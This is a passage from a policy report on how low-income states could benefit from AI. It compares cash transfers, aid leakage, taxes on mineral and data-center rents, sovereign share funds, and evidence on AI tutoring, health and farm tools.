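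A war or financial crisis could bring in aid and drive out private money at the same time, so Andersen and colleagues left out periods with such events. They also used only the part of each payment that followed from earlier commitments. The result held, and deposits did not start rising before the aid arrived.

The data do not show who owned the accounts. Local contractors might have sent honest earnings abroad for safety or to avoid tax. But if so, more money should have gone to havens when local firms did more of the work, and less did. More went there from corrupt countries and failed projects, although these differences were generally not statistically significant. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that most of the flows were probably illicit.

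Leakage was higher in countries that depended more on aid, at about 15 percent in the seven most dependent and about 4 percent in a broader group of 46. The 4 percent estimate could be due to chance. An earlier study with a similar method found that 15 percent of oil income leaked in countries with weak political institutions, so donors' monitoring may reduce theft of aid.

These are minimum estimates of theft, because they leave out money that officials spend at home or hide through shell companies. Even if only 7.5 percent leaks, the other 92.5 percent may not help poor people, because a government can waste it or spend it honestly on things that mostly benefit the rich.

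### Who gains from taxes and public spending

Nora Lustig, an economist at Tulane University, has compared household incomes before and after taxes and benefits in more than two dozen developing countries. Inequality fell in all of them, but in Ethiopia, Tanzania, Ghana, Nicaragua and Guatemala, more people were extremely poor afterward than before. This can happen when the poor lose some of their income but the rich lose a larger share of theirs. Ethiopia and Tanzania were low-income countries at the time.

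The results look much better when economists also count schools and clinics, usually valued at what the government spends on them. The family in the first section received $20 in benefits and paid $30 in taxes, which left it $10 poorer. If the government spends $60 on its child's place in primary school and $15 on its clinic visits, the family is $65 better off.

However, the family cannot buy food with a school place, and the place may be worth less than it costs. Surveys in seven African countries found that teachers were missing from their classrooms 44 percent of the time. If the child is taught for 56 percent of the school year, the $60 place provides about $34 worth of teaching.

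A tax on AI subscriptions would cost the poorest households little, because few of them subscribe. How much they gained would depend on how the government spent the money. A fuel subsidy would mostly help people with cars, while a primary school or a cash payment could help many more of the poor.

### How many people safety nets reach

Most low-income states lack a payment system that reaches most of their poor citizens. The World Bank's *Historic expansion in social protection in past decade* (2025) reports that three in four people in low-income countries have no social protection, which includes pensions and job programs as well as aid to the poor. At the current pace, covering everyone in extreme poverty worldwide would take another 18 years.

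Social assistance, meaning benefits that people receive without having paid in, reaches just over a fifth of people in low-income countries, according to *Wake-Up Call for Social Assistance?* (Okamura, Iyengar and Andrews, 2025). These countries spend 0.8 percent of GDP on it, or $16 per person a year, adjusted for local prices. If all of that went to a fifth of the population, each recipient would get $80 a year, or about 22 cents a day.

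Payments this small do little to reduce poverty. Across the countries with data, social assistance lifts 37 percent of extremely poor people above the poverty line, compared with between 0 and 2 percent in low-income countries. Tesliuc and Martinez Cordova (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, estimate that 98 percent of extremely poor people in low-income countries lack adequate coverage.

Many of these programs also depend on foreign money. Okamura and colleagues find that grants pay for 77 percent of social assistance in low-income countries affected by conflict or fragility. AI revenue could replace some of this aid as donors cut back, which might leave recipients no better off.

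### Four cash programs

Mobile phones now let governments and charities pay people who have no bank account. GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends cash to poor people, funded the first three programs in this table.

| Program | Recipients | Amount | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novissi in rural Togo | About 140,000 adults | $13–16 a month | Five months |
| Kenyan village trial | More than 10,500 households | About $1,000 per household | One-time grant |
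| Kenyan basic income study | More than 20,000 people | About $22.50 a month, or $500 at once | Up to 12 years |
| Iran's national payments | More than 70 million people | About $45 a month at first | Began in December 2010, with no end date |

**Novissi.** Togo started Novissi in April 2020 to help informal workers during COVID-19 restrictions. People registered by phone with their voter cards, and the government sent mobile money within minutes. It had no list of the rural poor, so for a later phase it worked with researchers to choose recipients in three steps:

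1. They used satellite images and survey data to find the 100 poorest cantons, or small districts.
2. They surveyed people by phone about their living standards and trained a computer model to relate the answers to patterns in calls, texts and other phone use.
3. They applied the model to everyone who registered, and the program paid those it estimated to be living on less than $1.25 a day.

The researchers, led by Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock, checked the method against household surveys. It wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the government's main alternatives, which chose recipients by location. But it wrongly excluded 9 to 35 percent more than a complete household register would have, which Togo did not have. About half of the people the method should have reached missed out. People without a phone or voter card could not register.

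Dennis Egger, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues studied grants to poor households in 653 Kenyan villages, randomly choosing which villages received the money. Where the program was most concentrated, the grants added more than 15 percent to the local economy in a year.

Recipients bought food, furniture and better roofs, often from neighbors and local shops. About a year and a half later, households that had received nothing were also spending around 13 percent more, almost the same gain as recipients. The researchers estimate that each dollar of grants raised local output by about $2.50, though the estimate is imprecise. Prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average, probably because shops and mills had been idle for part of the day and could serve more customers at little extra cost. In a 2025 follow-up, infant deaths had fallen by nearly half among families that received the grants.

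**The Kenyan basic income study.** Abhijit Banerjee, Michael Faye and colleagues compared three kinds of payment with no payment. Adults in 44 villages were promised about 75 cents a day for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages were promised the same amount for two years, and those in 71 others got about $500 at once.

After about two years, recipients were not working less overall, though many had moved from wage work to running their own businesses. The lump sums and the promise of 12 years of payments led people to start more businesses than the promise of two years did. Many people with the 12-year promise joined savings clubs, where members take turns collecting the pot, so they could turn small payments into a larger sum. A believable promise of future payments therefore seems to matter even before most of the money arrives.

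**Iran.** In December 2010, Iran sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had kept very low. To compensate, it began paying almost every citizen 455,000 rials a month and deposited the first payments before the increase. For the median household, the payments equaled nearly 30 percent of income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no overall fall in work, although some young people may have worked less.

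The payments cost more than the government gained from higher energy prices, so it borrowed from the central bank, which added to inflation. International sanctions also pushed prices up, and annual inflation passed 30 percent in 2012–13. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials for more than a decade, until it was worth very little.

### From a few villages to a whole country

The finding on work would probably hold in a permanent national program, at least for modest payments. Results from Kenya, Iran and Alaska are consistent with this. In Alaska, yearly oil dividends have not reduced overall employment. Permanent payments may also help children. Among the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, children from the poorest households stayed in school about a year longer after casino payments began. But these children live in a rich country with good schools, so the gain might be smaller in Malawi.

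The $2.50 multiplier would be less likely to hold. The Kenyan grants came from abroad, so local people did not pay for them. If Malawi taxed its own citizens to fund similar payments, taxpayers would spend less, offsetting some of the gain. AI money from abroad would avoid this problem, but a whole country has less spare capacity to draw on than a few hundred villages, because villages across the country cannot all get extra cement from the next district at once.

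It is also uncertain whether inflation would stay low. In the Philippines, a national program that gave money to poor families raised the prices of foods such as eggs and fish in remote villages where many families received it. Young children in families that did not qualify became more likely to be stunted, presumably because their parents could afford less of this food.

Paying $1 a day to everyone in a country at the top of the low-income group would equal 32 percent of national income. Paying only the poorest half would equal 16 percent. That is about as large as the Kenyan trial's effect on the local economy, but these payments would be made every year and across the whole country.

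That much foreign money could also hurt exporters. If the government sells the dollars for local currency to pay its citizens, the shilling may strengthen from 1,000 to 800 per dollar. A coffee farmer who exports $100 of beans then earns 80,000 shillings instead of 100,000. Economists call this "Dutch disease", after the effect of natural gas on Dutch industry. A country that cannot afford enough imported fuel and medicine might still welcome the dollars.

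None of this matters much for the small sums that AI taxes seem likely to raise soon. In the first section's example, the tax office collected $3 million in a country of 20 million people. Sending everyone 15 cents would be pointless, since transaction fees could take most of it. The money could instead pay about 8,200 people $1 a day for a year, before administrative costs.

### Paying governments or paying people

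Paying people directly bypasses many of the officials who might steal or waste the money. A global dividend fund could pay villagers by phone and then ask them whether the money had arrived. Recipients also know better than a ministry whether they need a goat, a roof or school fees.

But direct payment needs honest staff too. In 2022, GiveDirectly workers and others in the Democratic Republic of Congo stole about $900,000 meant for more than 1,700 families by registering the families' phone cards in a way that let them take the money. A foreign fund also needs the government's permission to operate, and the government could demand a share of the money or block payments to areas that support the opposition.

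The form of the payment also matters. Yelizarova points out that when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply because they needed cash and did not understand what the vouchers were worth. A fund that gave poor people shares in AI companies might have to restrict sales for the same reason.

Cash also cannot replace a government, because a family with an extra $1 a day can buy food but cannot buy a working court or stop an epidemic. Critics of bypassing the state argue that doing so keeps it weak, because donors hire away its best officials and politicians get less blame for failing to provide services. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group similarly concluded from Chad's experience that special arrangements outside the normal system tend to weaken it further. The group's later evaluation found that Chad's institutions improved only marginally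 between 2010 and 2020.

This argument is strongest against programs that run parallel schools and clinics for decades. It is weaker against cash, which needs few skilled staff and leaves people free to pay local taxes. Most studies have also not found that citizens think less of their government when foreigners pay for services. Giving money to a state does not necessarily strengthen it, as Chad shows.

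Shantayanan Devarajan, a former World Bank economist, and others have proposed that governments pay oil revenue to citizens and then tax some of it back. A government that receives $100 per person could pay out all of it and collect $40 in tax. It would have as much for public services as if it had kept $40 from the start, but citizens would know how much they had paid and might demand more in return. This possibility fits the evidence from Kananga, where tax collection brought more people to public meetings.

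The plan's weakness is that it relies on the same tax office that could not collect much before. If that office collects only half of what people owe, it has to charge them $80 to raise $40. A government could avoid this by withholding $40 and telling each citizen so, though people may care less about money they never held.

Governments can also get better at making payments themselves. In a randomized trial covering about 19 million people, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced fingerprint-linked bank cards for paying wages and pensions. The cards cut leakage from a public jobs program by about 40 percent and got wages to workers sooner. But when another Indian state, Jharkhand, required fingerprint checks for food rations, leakage did not fall at first, and some people entitled to rations lost part of them because they had not linked their identity numbers.

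Novissi combined the two approaches. Togo's government ran the program and kept the registration system, while a foreign charity paid for the rural phase and outside researchers checked who was missing out. A low-income state could use AI money the same way, and also pay for the list of poor households that Togo lacked.

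## Routes that depend less on taxing foreign profits

A low-income state can gain from AI by taxing the metals, land and electricity that the AI industry uses, buying shares in companies that profit from AI, or using AI in its own schools, clinics and farms. None of these routes requires the state to tax a foreign AI company's profit or wait for a donor.

### Taxing what cannot move

Data centers and the power lines that serve them contain a lot of copper. If demand grows faster than mines can expand, the price of copper rises, and the extra income earned by mines whose costs have not changed is rent. Cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so AI would raise demand for it mostly through robots and other battery-powered machines.

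Power sites can earn rent too. If a dam generates electricity for 3 cents a kilowatt-hour and a data center will pay 7 cents, the site earns a rent of 4 cents. Land in a growing city may become more valuable if AI makes most goods cheap, because nobody can produce more land. But land rents in Lilongwe will rise only if people there have more money to spend.

Governments usually charge mines a royalty, which is a percentage of the metal's value, and a tax on profit. Suppose it costs a mine $6,000 to produce a ton of copper, including an ordinary return for its investors. The government charges a 5 percent royalty and a 30 percent tax on what is left after the royalty and costs.

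| Copper price per ton | Rent | Royalty | Profit tax | Government's take as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,200 | $200 | $310 | Nothing | 155% |
| $9,000 | $3,000 | $450 | $765 | 41% |
| $12,000 | $6,000 | $600 | $1,620 | 37% |

Officials need to know only the metal's weight, purity and price to collect the royalty. But when prices are low, a royalty can exceed the mine's entire rent and force it to close. A profit tax avoids this problem but requires auditors who can check the mine's costs. Under a fixed royalty rate, the government's share of the rent falls slightly as prices rise, so some countries charge a higher rate at higher prices.

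The Democratic Republic of Congo already collects far more from mining than a low-income state could expect to collect from AI subscriptions. The IMF's *Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) projects the government's revenue from mining and oil at 5.1 percent of GDP in 2025, or about $4.7 billion. That is $44 for each of the country's 107 million people. By contrast, a full tax on AI companies' profits in a typical low-income state might raise less than 5 cents per person today.

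Even so, most of the mineral rent does not seem to reach the treasury. IISD's *Country Profile Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) puts the rent at 28.8 percent of GDP in 2021. Rents change a lot with metal prices, but if the share was similar in 2025, the government collected less than a fifth of the rent that year.

Reuters' *Congo copper exports hit record levels* (2026) reports that Congo exported 1.72 million tons of copper in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a $1,000 rise in the price per ton would bring in about $3.4 billion more a year. The country's 3.5 percent copper royalty and 30 percent profit tax would collect up to $1.1 billion of this, or about $10 per person. If the government collected only 13 percent, its average share of mineral and oil export revenue in 2025, it would get about $4 per person.

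AI would probably cause only part of any such price rise. The mining company BHP, which has an interest in high forecasts, estimated in 2024 that data centers used about half a million tons of copper a year, roughly 2 percent of world demand. It expected this to reach 3 million tons by 2050. Electric cars and power grids use much more.

Zambia, which is slightly richer than the low-income group, charges a copper royalty of 4 percent on the first $4,000 of the price per ton, rising in steps to 10 percent on anything above $7,000. PwC's *Zambia 2025 Mining Industry Report* (2025) gives the country's 2024 output as 820,676 tons. At $9,000 a ton, the royalty on that output would be about $490 million, or $23 per Zambian, if every mine paid in full.

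Zambia has often changed its mining taxes. It once relied on royalties alone, according to EITI, an organization that publishes data on governments' income from oil and mining. This raised companies' costs without raising government revenue, and in 2015 Zambia lowered the royalty and brought back a 30 percent profit tax. Frequent changes may discourage investors from opening new mines, and Zambia wants to nearly triple its copper output.

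Ore in the ground cannot move, but a small-scale miner can easily carry gold across a border. The Rio Times' *Zambia Plans Gold Tax Cut for Small Miners* (2026) reports that Zambia's government has proposed charging these miners a royalty of 3 percent instead of 6 on gold they sell to approved buyers, to keep the sales on record. Even at 3 percent, the government collects more from a recorded sale than from an undeclared one.

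DR Congo also has trouble enforcing its mining laws. A 2018 law requires mining companies to transfer 10 percent of their shares to Congolese citizens, with half of that going to employees. No company had complied by July 2026, according to Reuters (*Congo presses ahead with local ownership rule for miners despite industry concerns*, 2026). In November, the mines minister told senators that a new order adding 16 minerals to the royalty base would raise $13 million a month, while the senators cited an $800 million gap (Mann, *Congo Widens Mining Royalty to 16 Minerals*, 2026).

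A country that dominates a market can also push up the price. DR Congo, which produces about 70 percent of the world's cobalt, stopped exporting it from February to October 2025. The IMF finds that this contributed to a price increase of nearly 50 percent. But if a country halves its exports and the price rises by half, it earns 25 percent less until it sells the metal it has held back. High prices also encourage manufacturers to switch to cobalt-free batteries.

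Mineral taxes are the most proven of these routes for raising revenue, but they help only countries with minerals, and the money can easily be wasted or stolen. A land tax could work in any country, but most low-income states first need a record of who owns each plot and what it is worth.

### Hosting data centers

A data center is also hard to move, but most of the value inside it belongs to foreigners. Suppose a foreign company builds a 100-megawatt data center in a country of 20 million people and sells $1 billion of computing from it each year. A local subsidiary runs the building at a cost of $70 million and, under the arm's-length rule, earns a profit of 8 percent of that cost. The parent company owns the chips and keeps the rest of the profit abroad.

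| What the state receives | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Electricity sold at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour above cost | $17.5 million |
| Lease of state land | $1 million |
| 30% tax on the subsidiary's profit | $1.7 million |
| 20% tax on the wages of 100 staff earning $10,000 each | $0.2 million |
| Total | $20.4 million |

The state gets about $1 per person a year, which is much more than it could collect from local AI subscriptions but only 2 percent of the data center's sales. If AI becomes more valuable and sales double to $2 billion, the state still gets $20.4 million, because neither the lease nor the power bill depends on what the computing is worth. If the state attracts the company by offering electricity at cost and a tax holiday, it gets only about $1.2 million.

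The data center would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, enough to supply 1.75 million households with 500 kilowatt-hours each. In DR Congo, only 22.1 percent of people have electricity. Hosting makes more sense where a dam produces power that the grid cannot yet deliver to homes. Ethiopia's state power company, for example, has earned tens of millions of dollars a year by selling electricity to foreign bitcoin miners.

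A government could get a share of future gains by linking the power price to a data center's sales or by asking for shares in the company that owns the chips. A poor country with unreliable power would have little leverage to negotiate such terms. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) reports that Africa and Latin America together have 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and that about three-quarters of the data-center capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States.

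### Owning shares

Buying shares gives a state a claim on AI profits wherever companies earn them. It needs very little administrative capacity, since a few officials can buy a cheap fund that tracks the world's stock markets. American law generally exempts foreign governments from tax on dividends from American shares.

Consider a country with a GDP of $20 billion and 20 million people. At the end of each year for ten years, the government invests 1 percent of GDP, or $200 million, which is $10 per person. If the annual return after inflation is r, the fund is then worth:

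fund = $200 million × ((1 + r)¹⁰ − 1) ÷ r

| | 5% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|
| Fund after ten years | $2.52 billion | $4.06 billion |
| Yearly income from the fund | $126 million | $609 million |
| Yearly income per person | $6.29 | $30.46 |
| Fund after ten more years with no deposits or withdrawals | $4.10 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Yearly income per person at that point | $10.24 | $123 |

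The table holds GDP and population constant. A return of 5 percent is close to the long-run average for world shares, while 15 percent for ten years would take an extraordinary boom. If returns then fell back to 5 percent, the larger fund would pay about $10 per person a year, not $30.

Even if AI transforms the economy, shareholders may not earn 15 percent. Share prices already reflect expected profits, so a fund bought today earns unusually high returns only if companies beat those expectations. An index of listed companies also leaves out privately held AI developers. But it includes chipmakers, cloud companies and ordinary businesses that use AI, so the government doesn't have to guess which will make the most money.

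The fund would also act as insurance. If AI destroys the export jobs a poor country was counting on, companies' profits will probably be high, so the fund will pay the most when the country needs it.

The biggest drawback is the cost of borrowing. In April 2026, DR Congo borrowed $1.25 billion from international investors, paying 8.75 percent on the five-year part and 9.5 percent on the ten-year part, according to African Business' *DRC raises $1.25bn in first eurobond issue* (2026). With inflation at 2.5 percent, the higher rate is about 7 percent a year in real terms. If a government borrows $200 million at that rate to buy shares, it loses $4 million in a year when they return 5 percent after inflation and gains $16 million when they return 15 percent. It needs at least a one-in-five chance of the higher return to break even on average. Paying off such debt saves 7 percent a year with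 no risk, so a government that already has some should usually pay it off before buying shares.

The money also has urgent uses at home. One percent of GDP is more than low-income countries typically spend on social assistance, and about a thirteenth of their tax revenue. If a government buys shares instead of vaccines, people who live on a few dollars a day go without so that future citizens, who may be richer, can benefit.

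A large pool of savings also tempts politicians to spend it, as Chad's abolished fund for future generations shows. Nigeria's oil savings account held about $20 billion in early 2009 and less than $1 million by 2023. Timor-Leste, one of Asia's poorest countries, has done better. It has invested its oil revenue abroad since 2005 and had about $18 billion in the mid-2020s, although its governments regularly withdraw more than the 3 percent a year that the law treats as sustainable. Money held abroad is harder to steal, but foreign governments can freeze it, as the United States did with about $7 billion of Afghanistan's central bank reserves after the Taliban took power in 2021.

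A fund paid for with mineral revenue would avoid new borrowing, though the government would still have less to spend today. For most low-income states, a small fund is probably a reasonable hedge against transformative AI, but a large one is hard to justify while they borrow at 9 percent.

### Using AI at home

The World Bank advises developing countries to "adopt and adapt, then advance". A clinic can adopt an existing chatbot, a local company can adapt a free model to the country's language and medical rules, and a few countries with enough money and researchers can later build their own advanced models. Of the world's 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026.

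Adapting AI to local conditions matters because AI trained elsewhere can give bad advice. In Nigeria, a tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Another tool, which looks for eye damage from diabetes, rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in its training data.

Some of the best results so far are in tutoring. Rori, a math tutor that works by text message on basic phones, was tested in Ghana with about 1,000 children in 11 schools. Those who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than those who had only ordinary lessons, enough to move a child from 50th place in a group of 100 to about 36th. The World Bank equates this with nearly a year of extra learning, at a cost of about $5 per student. Because the sessions added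 to the time children spent on math, some of the gain may have come from practice that a workbook could have provided.

An AI profit tax might raise $900,000 in a country of 20 million, which would pay for 180,000 students at $5 each. A government could also find that money in its existing budget without taxing any AI company.

In health care, there is stronger evidence that AI improves clinicians' decisions than that it makes patients healthier. OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, studied 39,849 patient visits in 2025. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without one. But 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group later said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

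Another Kenyan trial tested PROMPTS, a service that answers mothers' questions by text message, at 40 health facilities. Mothers with access learned more and sought care more often. The World Bank finds that only 0.2 percent of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

In the Indian state of Telangana, researchers gave farmers in randomly chosen villages an early forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. The forecasts helped farmers differently depending on what they had expected. Some spent up to a third more on their farms, while others, able to avoid overplanting in a bad year, increased their net savings by up to $560.

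AI advice can also make people worse off. In a trial with 640 small businesses in Kenya, owners who could consult an AI adviser over WhatsApp did no better on average. Those whose businesses were already doing well did about 15 percent better, but those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems.

### Why the gains may be slow

The newsletter Under Development argues that poor countries will gain less from AI than rich ones because they lack what AI needs to be useful. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. For the region's poorest fifth, the cheapest internet-enabled device costs about 99 percent of a month's income. In a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh, only 5 percent kept digital patient records, so an AI assistant would often have no medical history to read.

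Models also perform worse on people missing from their training data. The developers of one skin-disease app reported about 70 percent accuracy, but when researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, the right diagnosis was among its top five predictions only 17 percent of the time.

Even good advice may not help if something else is the main problem. AI can spot a tumor on a scan, but the patient still needs drugs and radiotherapy. A farmer who learns about a better seed may have no credit to buy it. Organizations can also be slow to change. In an experiment with Indian textile firms, free consulting raised productivity by 17 percent. Most firms had never adopted the recommended practices on their own, although the practices were freely available.

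If AI becomes useful enough, companies and governments might invest in the missing power lines and phones. Mobile phones spread quickly in Africa even though few people had landlines. But *Under Development* points out that electricity has been useful for 140 years and half the region still lacks it.

This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of rapid national growth, but a weaker objection to narrow tools designed for poor places. Rori works on a weak network, and Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop diseases from a photograph, can run on a phone without an internet connection. In one test, Nuru did better than the government's farm advisers. But the trials mostly cover small programs with committed staff, and a ministry running the same tool in 5,000 schools would probably get weaker results.

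### Free models and new medicines

Open models let a country use AI without paying a foreign company for each question. A university in Malawi could download one, train it further on Chichewa and run it on its own computers. The original developer could not later raise the price or cut off access to that copy. The university would still need electricity, computers and skilled staff, and it might have to replace the model as better ones appeared.

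AI could also help poor countries through discoveries made elsewhere. A new malaria drug, for example, can save lives even in villages without a tax office, internet access or anyone who has used a chatbot. One country's use of the knowledge behind the drug doesn't leave less for others, but each country still has to pay for the pills and deliver them.

Klinova, who works on AI for development at the United Nations, warns that AI capable of discovering drugs may never be used on diseases that mainly affect the poor, because drug companies have long had little reason to invest in treatments for them. Suppose patients and governments could pay a total of $100 million for a new treatment that costs $80 million to discover and $150 million to test on people. If AI cuts the cost of discovery to $10 million, the company still has to spend $160 million to earn $100 million, so it won't develop the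 drug.

Donors can close this gap by promising to buy the drug if it works. In 2007, several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Manufacturers expanded production, and the vaccines have since reached hundreds of millions of children. A similar promise for AI-designed drugs would still depend on foreign money, but it would need far less than a global dividend, and the recipients would keep the benefit of the discovery even if the donors later stopped paying.
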